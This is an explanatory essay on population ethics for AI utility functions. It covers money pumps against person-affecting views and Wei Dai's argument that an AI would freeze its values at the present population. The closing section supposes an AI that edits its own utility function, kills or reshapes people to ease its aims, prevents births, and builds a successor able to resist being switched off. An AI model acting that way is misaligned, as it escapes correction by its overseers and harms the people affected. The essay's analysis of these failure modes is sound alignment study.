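Making the penalty finite is not enough without some such distinction. Suppose the annual penalty for a dead person starts at 1 unit when she dies and shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Each death then reduces the agent's utility by 100 units in total. The reduction is the same whether she dies at 30 or at 90, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to postpone anyone's death.

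The score has to reflect how much of her life a person loses, which is difficult to define. An obvious measure is the gap between the life she has and the life she would otherwise have had. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius examined a theory like this in a 2008 paper. *Life Extension versus Replacement*, an online discussion of the paper, explains that such a theory might favour extending a life over replacing it because never existing doesn't harm the potential newcomer. But it reports that Arrhenius found a list of problems with the theory, and that his paper leaves no workable way to give extension priority.

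If the agent's only options are to run the factory or close it, the victims aren't worse off than they would otherwise have been, because they wouldn't have existed. The agent again has no objection. If the operator then offers to release them, letting them die becomes a harm, even though the deaths themselves are the same.

A fixed standard would avoid this dependence on the available options. For example, the function might subtract 2.5 units for every year by which a life falls short of 80. The penalty would then be up to 100 units for killing someone at 40, or for poisoning an embryo so that the child dies at 40. But there would be no penalty for killing a woman of 85, and a penalty of 50 units for creating a child who will live happily to 60.

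The function could instead reward long lives by multiplying each person's lifetime well-being by the length of her life. A life of 80 years at 1 unit of well-being a year then scores 6,400, while two successive lives of 40 years score 1,600 each, so replacing someone halfway through loses half the value. Creating a mortal person is no longer a disaster, because any good life scores above zero.

But multiplying by lifespan also gives past suffering more weight the longer someone lives. Someone who dies after 40 years at −2 units a year scores −3,200. If she instead goes on to have 20 good years at 1 unit a year, her lifetime well-being rises from −80 to −60, but her score falls to −3,600, so the agent would prefer her to die at 40. The agent also wouldn't pay to close the factory, because people who live so briefly score almost nothing.

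An average can also take past people into account if it includes everyone who has ever lived and counts the dead as having zero well-being. Suppose two people have 10 and 4 units, for an average of 7. Killing the less happy one would raise an ordinary average to 10, but it would lower this average to 5. The factory's victims would also lower the average, so the agent has a reason to close the factory. However, people who die of old age have the same effect. Each one permanently increases the number by which the function divides later well-being, so there is again a lasting penalty for creating mortals.

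The function that subtracts 100 for each life cut short has neither problem. It also penalises the killing of people not yet born, so the agent will reject a policy that would benefit everyone now alive if it would lead to enough killings in later centuries.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer be neutral about creating people. If no life scores above zero, any risk to a future child is a reason not to have her, and nothing counts in favour of having her. A 1 per cent chance that someone will kill her gives her existence an expected score of −1, so the agent would prefer humanity to peacefully stop having children.

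Giving good lives a positive score would correct this, but it would also allow new lives to compensate for a killing. Suppose a full life scores 60. Killing someone who would have had a full life then lowers the total by 160, because her score falls from 60 to −100, while creating three people with full lives adds 180. If the agent could make room for the three only by killing her, it would kill her. A larger penalty would raise the number of new lives needed, but for any finite penalty, some number would be enough.

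## Trades and choices that leave the agent worse off by its own standard

The factory's operator could profit from the re-indexed agent because the agent's utility function changed each time the factory created someone. But some agents will lose money on trades that all take place before anyone is born. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (Shah, 2022), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example. It is aimed at people with person-affecting intuitions, the intuitions behind Narveson's slogan about being neutral on making happy people.

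### Three worlds and three trades

Shah imagines three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice, who has not been born. In World 1 she never exists, in World 2 she will be slightly happy, and in World 3 she will be very happy. The agent starts in World 1, and a trader makes three offers:

1. The agent receives $0.01 to move from World 1 to World 2. It accepts, because creating Alice is neutral and the cent is a gain.
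2. The agent pays $1.00 to move from World 2 to World 3. It accepts, because Alice is now going to exist and will be much happier.
3. The agent receives $0.01 to move from World 3 to World 1. It accepts, because whether Alice exists is neutral and the cent is a gain.

The agent is back in World 1 and has lost $0.98.

Giving some weight to the lives of extra people doesn't prevent this. Suppose a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units, but the agent divides this by ten when deciding whether she will exist at all. It will move from World 1 to World 2 for nothing and pay 1 unit to reach World 3. It will then accept 0.5 units to return to World 1, because Alice's existence counts for only 0.2, and so end up half a unit worse off than when it started.

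### The constituency principle

The agent makes these trades because it compares two worlds at a time and counts only the people who exist in both. This rule is Broome and Morton's constituency principle, which covers two histories with the same people except for one extra person, whose life would be good.

In Broome's first example against the constituency principle, a couple can have no child, a child at 1 or a child at 2, and their choice affects nobody else. The principle implies that having no child is exactly as good as having a child at 1 and exactly as good as having a child at 2. But a child at 2 is better than a child at 1, because the child exists in both histories. This is a contradiction, since two things that are each exactly as good as a third must be as good as each other. Shah's worlds have the same structure, and the cents turn the agent's indifference into a preference.

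In another of Broome's examples, the principle produces a circle of strict preferences even without the cents. The example has three possible people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, and six options.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | never exists |
| B | 2 | never exists | never exists |
| C | 3 | never exists | 1 |
| D | never exists | never exists | 2 |
| E | never exists | 1 | 3 |
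| F | never exists | 2 | never exists |

B is better than A on the constituency principle, because only Ann exists in both and she has 2 in B and 1 in A. C is better than B for the same reason, and each later option is better than the one before it. But A is better than F, because Ben has 3 in A and 2 in F. An agent that paid a little for each improvement would make six payments and end up with the option it started with.

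This example also counts against Larry Temkin's defence of circular rankings, because the same consideration, Ann's well-being, decides both of the first two steps, and those steps alone place C above A. But A and C each contain one person at 1 and one at 3, so Broome concludes that they must be equally good.

An agent that sees all its options at once can still choose sensibly by following the intuition behind the principle. Broome considers the idea that a person's well-being is good only on condition that she exists. An agent that accepted this idea and chose among all three of Shah's worlds would pick World 1 or World 3 and stay there. Broome rejects the idea as a theory of which outcomes are better, because it still implies the contradiction. The agent also can't use it to decide about the second child, where the preferences form a strict circle.

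### Which agents refuse which trade

A re-indexed agent would avoid Shah's money pump. Alice is never alive during the trading, so the agent would take the first cent and then refuse to pay a dollar for her happiness. It would end in World 2 with one cent more than it started with.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment on Shah's post that four well-known families of person-affecting views all avoid the pump:

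- Presentists refuse to pay the dollar, because Alice does not exist yet.
- Necessitarians refuse to pay the dollar too, because Alice's existence depends on what they choose.
- Actualists may refuse to return to World 1, because if they refuse, Alice will actually exist and her happiness counts.
- Harm minimisers refuse to move to World 2, because Alice would be worse off there than in World 3.

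Harm minimisers measure harm by how far a person's well-being falls short of what it could have been, and hold that never existing harms nobody. The view that the pump does exploit is close to what Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls comparativism, which treats people as extra if they exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared. Its defenders usually add a rule for choices among three or more options. Shah accepted Thornley's point and replied that the post was about the intuitions people typically have, which he thought none of the four families captured as well as this view did.

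The re-indexed agent's escape depends on timing, however. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, noted that if the trader waits until Alice is born to offer the improvement, a presentist will pay the dollar. It will then refuse to go back to World 1, since that would mean killing Alice. By the standard the agent held before the birth, it has lost $0.99 for nothing. By its later standard, it has bought a great deal of happiness for a dollar, so this is a change of mind rather than a full money pump like the ransom payments at the factory. If the agent foresees the later purchase, it will turn down the first cent.

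Ben Millwood, in the same discussion, found this dependence on time unreasonable. He imagined a presentist who receives the dollar offer when Alice's mother has just gone into labour. The presentist would need to call the hospital and ask whether Alice had been born before deciding whether to accept, even though the answer would make no difference to how Alice's life went.

### What foresight can and can't prevent

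An agent that follows the constituency principle can also avoid Shah's pump by looking ahead. It would later accept a cent to return to World 1, so it predicts that paying the dollar would gain it nothing and stays in World 2. Shah replies that the pump targets agents with a local decision rule, which evaluates each trade without regard to later ones. He doubts that adding predictions of the agent's later choices to such a rule would work well.

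That doubt is justified, because a different series of offers will catch an agent with foresight. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson published a pump of this design in 2020, and it is easy to adapt to Alice:

1. The agent can pay $0.50 for World 3, which ends the trading, or wait.
2. If it waits, it can take World 2 and $0.02, which ends the trading, or wait again.
3. If it waits again, it can have World 3 for nothing, or World 1 and $0.01.

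At the last stage, the agent would take World 1 and the cent, because it is neutral about whether Alice exists. Knowing this, at the middle stage it would prefer World 2 and two cents. So at the start it is choosing between World 3 for $0.50 and World 2 with two cents. Alice exists in both, and her extra happiness in World 3 is worth up to a dollar to the agent, so it pays the $0.50. It could have had World 3 for nothing by waiting twice and then choosing it.

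One commenter on Shah's post suggested a view on which creating a happy person is neutral but going from a happy person to nobody is bad. Shah agreed that if the loss is as large as the well-being she would have had, nobody can exploit the agent through a series of trades, because it never accepts a trade that lowers total well-being. But the agent needs to know which outcome is the default. Preventing human extinction averts an enormous loss if the agent assumes that future generations will exist, but if it assumes that they won't, preventing extinction merely creates happy people, which the view treats as neutral.

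### A better outcome that the agent never reaches

Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, raises a problem for actualism that doesn't involve money or a trader. He criticizes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that we should respect the interests of future people, but only of those who will actually exist. In his Case One, the agent makes up to two choices, and the first determines whether Bob will exist.

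```
First choice
├── stop ─────────────────────── Alice 3
└── go on
    └── Second choice
        ├── favour Bob ───────── Alice 2, Bob 5
        └── favour Alice ─────── Alice 4, Bob 1
```

The agent can't control its second choice when it makes the first, but it can predict it. An actualist agent that adds up well-being reasons backwards from the end:

1. If it reached the second choice, both Alice and Bob would be actual people, so it would count both. Favouring Bob gives a total of 7 and favouring Alice gives 5, so it would favour Bob.
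2. Going on would therefore leave Alice with 2.
3. The agent is in fact going to stop, so Alice is the only person who will ever exist and the only one who counts. She gets 3 if it stops and 2 if it goes on, so it should stop.

Yet Alice would have had 4 if the agent had gone on and then favoured her. The agent made every choice that actualism requires, and those choices left the only person who counts worse off than she could have been.

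Gustafsson says that a theory should never do this. Suppose one outcome is better than another for everyone whose interests matter, and some series of choices open to the agent would lead to it. Then it can't be true that the agent ought to make every choice in a series that leads to the worse outcome. He calls this Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto. (A Pareto principle favours what is better for everyone, and "status-confined" means that "everyone" includes only the people who count.)

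The result doesn't depend on adding up well-being. A theory will favour Bob at the second choice as long as it ranks one outcome above another when it is better for everyone who counts, and ranks two outcomes equally when they differ only in who has which level of well-being. On such a theory, Alice at 2 and Bob at 5 is as good as Alice at 5 and Bob at 2, which is better for both of them than Alice at 4 and Bob at 1.

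A re-indexed agent with foresight also stops at 3, as long as Bob would be born before the second choice. It is in the same position as the sophisticated parents who decide not to have a second child.

A defender of actualism might reply that Alice could have had 4 only in a world that also contained Bob, where his interests would have counted and he would have had 1 instead of 5. Gustafsson calls this a distraction, since Bob does not actually exist. But the reply has some force, because the supposedly better outcome would be unacceptable under actualism if the agent brought it about.

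### The same people, but worse off

Case Two avoids this reply, because Bob exists in neither the outcome that the agent reaches nor the better one that it misses.

```
First choice
├── stop ─────────────────────── Alice 2
└── go on
    └── Second choice
        ├── create Bob ───────── Alice 1, Bob 7
        └── don't create Bob ─── Alice 3
```

Gustafsson stipulates that the agent would create Bob if it reached the second choice. Bob would then be an actual person, so creating him would be better according to actualism, with a total of 8 rather than 3. The agent foresees that going on would leave Alice with 1, so it stops and she gets 2. But it could have given her 3 by going on and not creating Bob. The result is the same if the agent averages instead of adding, because the average at the second choice is 4 with Bob and 3 without him.

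This breaks a principle that is harder to reject, which Gustafsson calls Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto. Suppose two outcomes contain exactly the same people, one is better for all of them, and the agent could reach the better one. Under this principle, it can't be true that the agent ought to make every choice that leads to the worse outcome.

The stipulation matters more here than in Case One, though. Suppose the agent would *not* create Bob at the second choice. Bob would then never exist, so only Alice would count, and actualism would favour giving her 3 instead of 1. The agent would foresee this and go on, and Alice would get 3. Actualism therefore doesn't force every agent into the worse outcome. But if an agent is disposed to create Bob, actualism endorses that disposition and then requires the agent to stop at 2 because of it.

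Case Two does not leave the re-indexed agent worse off by its own standard. Bob can't already be alive at the second choice, since one of the remaining options is that he never exists. The agent still counts only Alice, so it continues and gives her 3.

### Judging whole plans

An actualist could try to avoid this problem by ignoring predictions about its later choices. Under possibilism, which resembles naive choice, the agent should take the first step of the best plan it *could* carry out, whether or not it would finish.

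Possibilism doesn't help in Case One. The best plan for Alice is to go on and then favour her, so the agent ought to go on. At the second choice, Bob counts as well, so the agent ought to favour him. An agent that did both would leave Alice with 2, when stopping would have given her 3. Possibilism avoids the failure in Case Two, where following it gives Alice 1 and Bob 7. No other outcome with those two people is better for both.

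Gustafsson's Case Three closes off this escape by adding another choice.

```
First choice
├── stop ─────────────────────────── Alice 1
└── go on
    └── Second choice
        ├── create Bob now ───────── Alice 2, Bob −8
        └── wait
            └── Third choice
                ├── create Bob ───── Alice −2, Bob −2
                └── never create him ─ Alice −1
```

Gustafsson stipulates that the agent will stop, but that if it went on, it would wait and then create Bob. Therefore, only Alice is actual at the first choice. The best plan for her is to go on and create Bob immediately, which gives her 2, so the agent ought to go on.

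At the later choices, both Alice and Bob would be actual. The total is −6 if the agent creates Bob immediately, −4 if it creates him later, and −1 if it never creates him. The agent therefore ought to wait and then not create him. These choices would leave Alice alone at −1, although she would have been alone at 1 if the agent had stopped.

No agent could carry out all these instructions. If it waited and then did not create Bob, he would never exist, so only Alice would count. The agent would then have been wrong to wait, because creating Bob immediately would have given Alice 2. Gustafsson concludes that every path through Case Three violates the theory at some point.

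However, the case works only because the agent ignores Bob's misery at the first choice. Thornley explains that many person-affecting views are asymmetric: they ignore the good lives of extra people but count the bad ones in full. On such a view, creating Bob immediately scores −6 even at the first choice, so the agent would stop and Alice would have 1. An asymmetric actualist who judges whole plans can therefore escape Cases Two and Three, but not Case One, where both of Bob's possible lives are good.

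### Holding the constituency fixed

The trouble in Case One begins when Bob becomes one of the people who count. In a footnote, Gustafsson considers a version of actualism that counts the same people at every choice, including choices the agent will never reach. Since the agent will actually stop, only Alice would count at the second choice too, and the agent would favour her. He calls this view Super-Strong Actualism and gives two objections to it.

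One is that an agent at the second choice could not apply the rule. It would have gone on instead of stopping, and as far as it could tell, the world it was in would be the actual one. It would see Bob there and have no reason to think of him as merely possible.

His other objection is that the rule would ignore Bob. If favouring Alice gave her 2 instead of 4, the agent would be choosing between Alice at 2 with Bob at 5, and Alice at 2 with Bob at 1. The agent would be indifferent, although the second option is worse for Bob and no better for anyone.

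Only the objection about Bob's treatment also applies to an agent with a frozen utility function. Such an agent has a list of the people who existed on a certain date, and it can check the list without knowing which world is actual. In Case One, if it freezes its function while only Alice exists, it goes on and then favours her, giving her 4. It doesn't want to change course when Bob arrives. It also can't violate either of Gustafsson's sequential principles, because it never rejects an outcome that would be better for everyone on its list.

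But freezing makes the objection about Bob worse, because the agent actually reaches the second choice and Bob exists by then. The agent could use his well-being to break ties, so that he gets the 5 when Alice gets 2 either way. But it would still lower his well-being from 5 to 1 if this raised hers from 2 to 2.01. In Case Three, it would immediately create Bob with a well-being of −8 to raise Alice's from 1 to 2.

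### Hare's two kinds of actualism

Gustafsson's argument applies to strong actualism, a term from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Caspar Hare. On this view, every option should be judged by its effects on the people who actually exist, given what the agent in fact chooses. On weak actualism, each option should be judged by its effects on the people who would exist if the agent chose *that* option. Gustafsson sets weak actualism aside because it conflicts with plausible principles about the logic of "ought".

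Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, accepts part of strong actualism but finds counterexamples to the rest. Suppose we must create either Misery, who would have a miserable life, or Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. Under strong actualism, if we create Misery, only she counts, and it would have been better for her if we had created Moremisery instead. By the same reasoning, if we create Moremisery, we should have created Misery. So whichever person we create, strong actualism implies that we should have created the other.

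Jack Spencer's repair, stable actualism, rules out what he calls elusive permission, where an option is wrong if chosen but permissible if the agent chooses something else. He still allows options to be permissible only if chosen. For example, he thinks we may decline to create a happy person, but if we do create her, declining would have been wrong because it would have been worse for her.

This gives an actualist a better reply to Case One. Suppose the agent could pick any of the three outcomes in a single choice. Under strong actualism, if it stopped, it should have given Alice 4 and Bob 1, but if it gave them 4 and 1, it should have given them 2 and 5. The permission to favour Alice is elusive, so on Spencer's principle the agent may never favour her. Its failure to reach the outcome that favours her is then less troubling, because it was never permitted to bring that outcome about.

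The reply doesn't work for Case Two, where the better outcome is Alice alone at 3. If the agent chose that outcome, only Alice would exist, and no other option would be better for her, so Spencer's principle permits choosing it.

### Looking at the whole menu

The harm minimisers do better in Gustafsson's cases. In Case One, stopping harms Alice by 1, since she could have had 4. Favouring Bob harms Alice by 2, and favouring Alice harms Bob by 4. The agent stops because that does the least harm, and it can explain why Alice doesn't get 4. It would also favour Bob if it reached the second choice, so foreseeing that choice gives it no reason to change its plan. In Case Two it gives Alice 3, which harms nobody, and in Case Three it stops.

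| Agent | Case One | Case Two | Case Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualist with foresight, as stipulated | Alice 3 | Alice 2 | Alice 1 |
| Re-indexed with foresight | Alice 3 | Alice 3 | Alice 2, Bob −8 |
| Frozen before Bob exists | Alice 4, Bob 1 | Alice 3 | Alice 2, Bob −8 |
| Harm minimiser | Alice 3 | Alice 3 | Alice 1 |
| Maximiser of total well-being | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 1, Bob 7 | Alice 1 |

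The drawback is that the ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Lukas Gloor defended this dependence in the discussion of Shah's post. He imagined a selfish millionaire who accepts $1,000 to have a child and then raises her with only the resources of a poor household. This seems bad because the millionaire could easily have given her a better start, whereas it seems fine for a poor family to have a child with the same prospects if they devote everything they have to her. Gloor would therefore refuse the first cent in Shah's pump, because Alice could have a much better life in World 3.

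A harm minimiser can also use dependence on the menu to answer an argument by Tomi Francis, which Thornley described in the same discussion. Francis starts with a hundred people. Making them slightly better off and adding ten billion people with happy lives seems to be an improvement. Making the hundred slightly worse off again and the ten billion much better off seems to be another. The hundred are back where they began, so the only overall change is the addition of ten billion happy people. If both steps are improvements, adding those people must be good. The harm minimiser can deny that the first step is an improvement when the second is also available, because stopping after the first would harm the ten billion.

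An agent that minimises harm can change its mind without learning anything new, because some of its options disappear as time passes. Suppose the agent can give Alice 1 and Bob 10. If it declines, it will later choose between giving Alice 4 without creating Bob, and giving Alice 6 and Bob 1. At the start, these three outcomes involve harms of 5, 2 and 9, so the agent plans to give Alice 4 and not create Bob.

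Once the agent has turned down the chance to give Bob 10, the most Bob can have is 1. Giving Alice 6 and Bob 1 now harms nobody, while leaving Alice at 4 harms her by 2. A naive agent therefore switches to giving Alice 6 and Bob 1, the outcome it originally ranked last. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch and gives Alice 1 and Bob 10 at the start, a harm of 5, because it expects that it would abandon the plan to leave Alice at 4, which has a harm of only 2.

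The agent could prevent the switch by always measuring harm against its original menu. It would then have a history-dependent utility function, and its ranking of the remaining outcomes would never change. But an offer it turned down long ago could determine whether it may create Bob today, even if the old offer would affect nobody now alive in any other way.

### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent would give Alice 4 in Case One by deciding at the start to go on and favour her, then keeping to that decision when Bob arrived. Gustafsson's stipulation that the agent can't control its later choice doesn't refute this, because a resolute agent would have a different disposition and so would face a different case. But at the second choice it would violate actualism, which by then requires it to favour Bob. It would also have to justify taking 4 units from him to honour a decision it made when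 he didn't count.

MichaelStJules defended the sophisticated agent that stops. He imagined someone who would like to have a child if parenting were not too much trouble, but who knows that once the child existed, she ought to work much harder for it. She stays childless, and he thought this was her own business, since nobody else is worse off. This is persuasive when the agent is the one left worse off by its caution. In Case One, however, the person who gets 3 instead of 4 is Alice, and she may have had no part in the decision.

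### Separate selves and separate standpoints

The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for a person to do depends only on her beliefs and desires at that moment. On this view, rationality does not require her to be consistent over time. Her earlier and later selves are like different people, who can each act rationally and still produce a result that is bad for both. Similarly, two rivals who each spend heavily on advertising and cancel out each other's efforts need not be irrational. A series of losing trades would then be unfortunate, but it would not prove that any single choice was a mistake.

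This is a reasonable defence of an agent whose desires change when someone is born. It is a weaker defence of a moral theory, because the agent follows the same theory at every stage. If two people follow the same advice and both do worse by the standard of that advice, the advice is flawed even if neither person is irrational. The defence also doesn't show that the agent should accept the loss, since an agent that could bind its later self at the start would still have a reason to do so.

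A more radical reply is that ethics need not provide a single ranking of outcomes that contain different people. Broome and Morton discuss one version, in which the intuition about creating people concerns what we ought to choose rather than which outcome is better. The circular ranking in the case of the second child then becomes three separate pieces of advice, one for each pair of options. These don't contradict each other, but as Broome says, the reply needs a theory of what to do when all three options are open, and why.

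Gloor attempts to supply part of that theory. He thinks existing people are free to decide what kind of future they want, as long as the people they create would have no fair complaint against them. For example, people need not have children, but if they do, they owe those children a high standard of care. He doesn't think there is a neutral way to combine existing people's wishes and new people's complaints into one measure of value. Shah agreed that an agent would avoid the pump if it followed a rule of creating people only if it satisfies their preferences as well as possible. He also said that his own argument should probably not sway someone who thinks a non-consequentialist theory is true.

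A trader can still exploit an agent that has given up the single ranking, because the exploitation depends only on the agent's choices. An agent that thinks it ought to accept each of Shah's three offers loses $0.98 whether or not it believes that any of the worlds is better than another. Gloor's rule avoids the loss because it forbids the agent to create a slightly happy Alice when it could easily make her very happy.

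## An AI that fixes its values at the present population

An AI that can edit its own code can bind its later self without setting up a trust. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, posted on LessWrong in January 2010, Wei Dai argued that an AI with a re-indexed utility function should see a reason to do this as soon as it could reflect on itself.

His argument is about preferences rather than well-being. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, added up over everyone who counts. Let sᵢ(h) be how well history h satisfies the preferences of person i. Wei Dai compares three utility functions, which differ only in their constituencies:

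- U(h) adds up sᵢ(h) over everyone who exists at any time in h.
- U′(h) adds up sᵢ(h) over everyone who exists when the AI makes its decision.
- U″(h) adds up sᵢ(h) over everyone who existed at T₀, the moment when the AI adopted this function.

U′ is a re-indexed utility function and U″ is a frozen one.

### From U to U″

The problem with U goes back to a question a user called DanielLC asked in 2007 on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If the aim is to make people's preferences match the universe, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences? Wei Dai thought a superintelligent AI maximising U might do that by persuading people to be content with what they have. It might also kill everyone and create new people who are easier to please.

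Suppose an AI can give ten people 8 units of satisfaction each, for a total of 80. It can instead kill them, which leaves each at −20, and create 1,000 people who want only a blue sky and score 10 each. U still counts the ten victims, because they exist in that history, but the total is 9,800, so the AI chooses the second option.

Hal Finney, commenting on Wei Dai's post, was less worried about persuasion. He thought there were probably strong limits to how far anyone could persuade people, and he pointed to a long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as it is. Wei Dai replied that if persuasion failed, the AI would modify people physically. He also imagined an AI that can't persuade anyone and builds a cleverer one to advise it. The second AI alters the first to be perfectly satisfied with the way things are, and both then shut down, leaving humanity unchanged.

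U′ removes the reward for replacing people, because the AI ignores the satisfaction of the 1,000 newcomers when it decides whether to create them. It also removes the reward for persuasion, provided the AI judges each history by the preferences people have when it decides rather than those it could give them.

But U′ changes whenever someone is born or dies. An AI that understood this would expect its later self to pursue different aims, and could prevent that by switching to U″. Wei Dai describes the resulting AI as reflectively consistent, meaning it has no incentive to change its utility function again.

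### What the switch is worth

In a hypothetical example, ten people live beside a forest, and another 30 will arrive in a few years whatever the AI does. Each of the ten scores 8 if the forest stays and 2 if the AI clears it for farmland. The newcomers will have the opposite preferences, scoring 2 with the forest and 8 with farmland.

| History | The 10 present people | The 30 newcomers | U′ before they arrive | U′ after they arrive |
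|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 80 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Clear it for farmland | 20 | 240 | 20 | 260 |

If the AI leaves U′ in place, it will clear the forest once the newcomers arrive, leaving the present people with 20. If it switches to U″ now, it will keep the forest and they will have 80. The switch is therefore worth 60 by the AI's present standard, and the AI would accept any smaller loss to make it. Even if the newcomers have only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the switch is worth 6.

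After switching, the AI will always rank the forest 60 ahead of farmland. If it had kept U′, it would eventually have ranked farmland 120 ahead. In either case it would approve of the function it has, so its approval is not evidence that it chose well.

T₀ is also arbitrary, because it depends on when the AI happens to become able to modify itself. If it gained that ability only after the 30 people arrived, and more were expected, it would fix its values at the population of 40 instead. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to add like-minded people first.

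Deaths can create the same incentive without any births. The ten may want the forest to outlive them, but U′ stops counting each of them when they die. Under U″, the AI would keep protecting the forest for them after their deaths.

The incentive to self-modify does not depend on counting preferences either. The agent that tolerated the factory had the same incentive, though its utility function counted deaths. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) make the general point that an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might try to modify its future preferences or restrict its future decisions if it knew that it would disagree with its future choices. They add that such a system would not necessarily be irrational, but that it would be harder to align with human values.

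### When the incentive disappears

The AI gains nothing by fixing its values at the present population if the newcomers' preferences don't change its ranking. If the 30 also liked the forest, U′ would favour keeping it both before and after they arrived.

The incentive can also disappear if the present people care enough about the newcomers. Suppose every unit of satisfaction for a newcomer adds μ units to the present people's total. Before the newcomers arrive, the AI then rates the forest at 80 + 60μ and farmland at 20 + 240μ. The switch is worth the difference, 60 − 180μ, as long as that is positive. It is worth 42 if μ is 0.1 and 24 if μ is 0.2. If μ is one third or more, the switch is worth nothing, because the present people already rate farmland at least as highly as the forest.

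In the case of the second child, increasing concern for her at first made binding more attractive, because the parents could still decide whether to have her. Here the newcomers are coming anyway, so more concern for them always weakens the incentive to bind. If the AI has only two options, the incentive disappears entirely. If it could clear any fraction of the forest, its earlier and later selves would probably disagree about how much to clear, and a smaller incentive would remain.

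Several commenters thought this kind of concern largely solves the problem. One, Kutta, pointed out that people already care deeply about their future selves, future people and animals, and argued that adding anyone else to the AI's utility function would be arbitrary. Another admitted that people are short-sighted by default, but thought an AI that acted on what people would want if they were wiser would be unlikely to develop values so fixed in time.

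Both replies depend on how much people care, or would care on reflection. If μ is really 0.2, faithfully adding up the ten people's preferences still leads to a forest that 30 others would rather clear.

The present people might also object to the freeze itself. If each of them lost 7 units from knowing that the AI would never listen to their children, their total under the freeze would fall from 80 to 10. They would have 20 if the AI kept U′, so the AI would keep U′.

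Finally, an AI that makes only one decision has no later self to disagree with. This condition came up in the same discussion, when Stuart Armstrong suggested that a simple rule could stop an AI from manipulating people's preferences. The AI would judge each action by people's current preferences, ignore any change the action made to them, and treat deaths as very bad. For example, it would decide whether to industrialise a tribe according to what the tribe wanted beforehand. If it went ahead, it would base later decisions on what the industrialised tribe wanted.

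The commenter JustinShovelain asked what would stop this AI from immediately changing itself to permanently care only about people's current preferences. Another, arbimote, noted that the AI could put someone into cryonic storage, which might not count as death, and then disregard her because she no longer had current preferences. Armstrong conceded that the rule didn't work as he had hoped. He said his original version had worked reasonably well, but he had designed it for machines that are used once.

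JustinShovelain's question also applies to U″. Even if the same ten people count forever, their preferences may change, so an AI with U′ would have a reason to fix those preferences as well as the set of people who count.

### Successors, births and upbringing

Designers who noticed this incentive might prevent the AI from editing its own utility function, but the AI could achieve the same result by building a second machine that protected the forest permanently. Once the newcomers arrived, however, the first AI would rate farmland 120 ahead of the forest and would try to switch the second machine off, so the second machine would have to be able to resist its builder. An AI that edits itself avoids this problem because its later self would have no reason to undo the change.

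Preventing the births would also work, because U′ would then never change and the ten would keep their forest. The AI gives no weight to what the 30 would have enjoyed, so it would give up as many as 60 units to do this too. Suppose the ten would like the newcomers to come and would lose 30 units in total if they didn't. Preventing the births would then leave the ten with 50 units, which is worse than the 80 they would have if the AI switched to U″ without giving up any units, but better than the 20 they would have if it did nothing.

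An AI that could either freeze its values or prevent the births would freeze its values if that took less than 30 units. If its designers had blocked self-modification and it couldn't build a successor, it would prevent the births. Blocking self-modification could therefore make things worse for the newcomers. An AI with U″ would have no reason to fear that new people would change its aims, but it might still oppose births for other reasons, such as competition for land.

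The AI might also let the newcomers come but influence what they want. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines a related problem in agents that learn their values while they act. Such an agent acts on its current values while it is still learning, so it has many opportunities to steer what it learns. For example, if it learned by asking people questions, it could choose whom to ask, or wait until they were tired. Similarly, an AI with U′ could raise the newcomers to love forests. If all 30 came to score 8 with the forest and 2 with farmland, the later AI would keep the forest without any change to its code.

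This last method scores much better because everyone ends up satisfied. It also brings back DanielLC's question, since the AI would again be changing preferences to suit the universe. Judging histories by existing preferences doesn't prevent this, because the newcomers have no preferences yet when the AI makes its plans.

### Which utility function is the current one?

In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that an AI would have to be badly programmed to switch from U′ to U″. He pointed out that U′ varies over time while U″ always keeps the value U′ had at the start, so the two functions will give different values to the same future. He concluded that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

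Wei Dai's definition can be read in at least two ways. On the more natural reading, the AI evaluates every option, including changes to itself, by counting only the people who exist when it chooses, since the definition refers to those who exist "at the time of decision". Before the newcomers arrive, only the ten count in the decision about whether to switch. Switching gives them 80 instead of 20, so the argument holds.

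On the other reading, the time-dependent function defines a single score that covers all dates. For example, the AI could add up the score that each date's constituency gives to the history. With one date before the newcomers arrive and one after, keeping the forest scores 80 + 140 = 220, and clearing it scores 20 + 260 = 280. This AI would refuse to switch to U″ because the switch would lower its total by 60, so Porter is right about this kind of AI.

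But an AI that adds up the scores this way counts the newcomers before they exist, because the sum includes their scores at the second date. It therefore has the same motive to replace people as it had under U. If it leaves the original ten alone and nobody else arrives, they score 80 at each date, or 160 in total. If it kills them and creates the 1,000 people who want a blue sky, the ten score −200 at the first date and the 1,000 score 10,000 at the second. The total is again 9,800. Adding more dates widens the gap, because the newcomers count at every later date and the ten who were killed do not.

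A reply to Porter similarly noted that an AI that tried to maximise its score over all time would be caring about people who don't yet exist, which conflicts with the function it started with. Porter's objection therefore shows that the designers must specify what the AI maximises, but neither of these specifications gives them what they wanted from U′, because one gives the AI a reason to freeze its values and the other gives it a reason to replace people.

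### Is the frozen outcome a good one?

An AI that will never again want to change its values may still have the wrong ones. Wei Dai asked whether the future of the universe should depend only on the preferences of whoever was alive at some arbitrary time. He presumed that utilitarians would not want this. He later explained that he was not a utilitarian but had written the post out of some intellectual sympathy with utilitarianism.

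The example supports his doubt. Freezing the AI's values gives the ten people 60 more units and the newcomers 180 fewer. If 3,000 people with the same tastes arrived instead of 30, they would get 18,000 fewer, and the AI would still keep the forest for the sake of the original ten.

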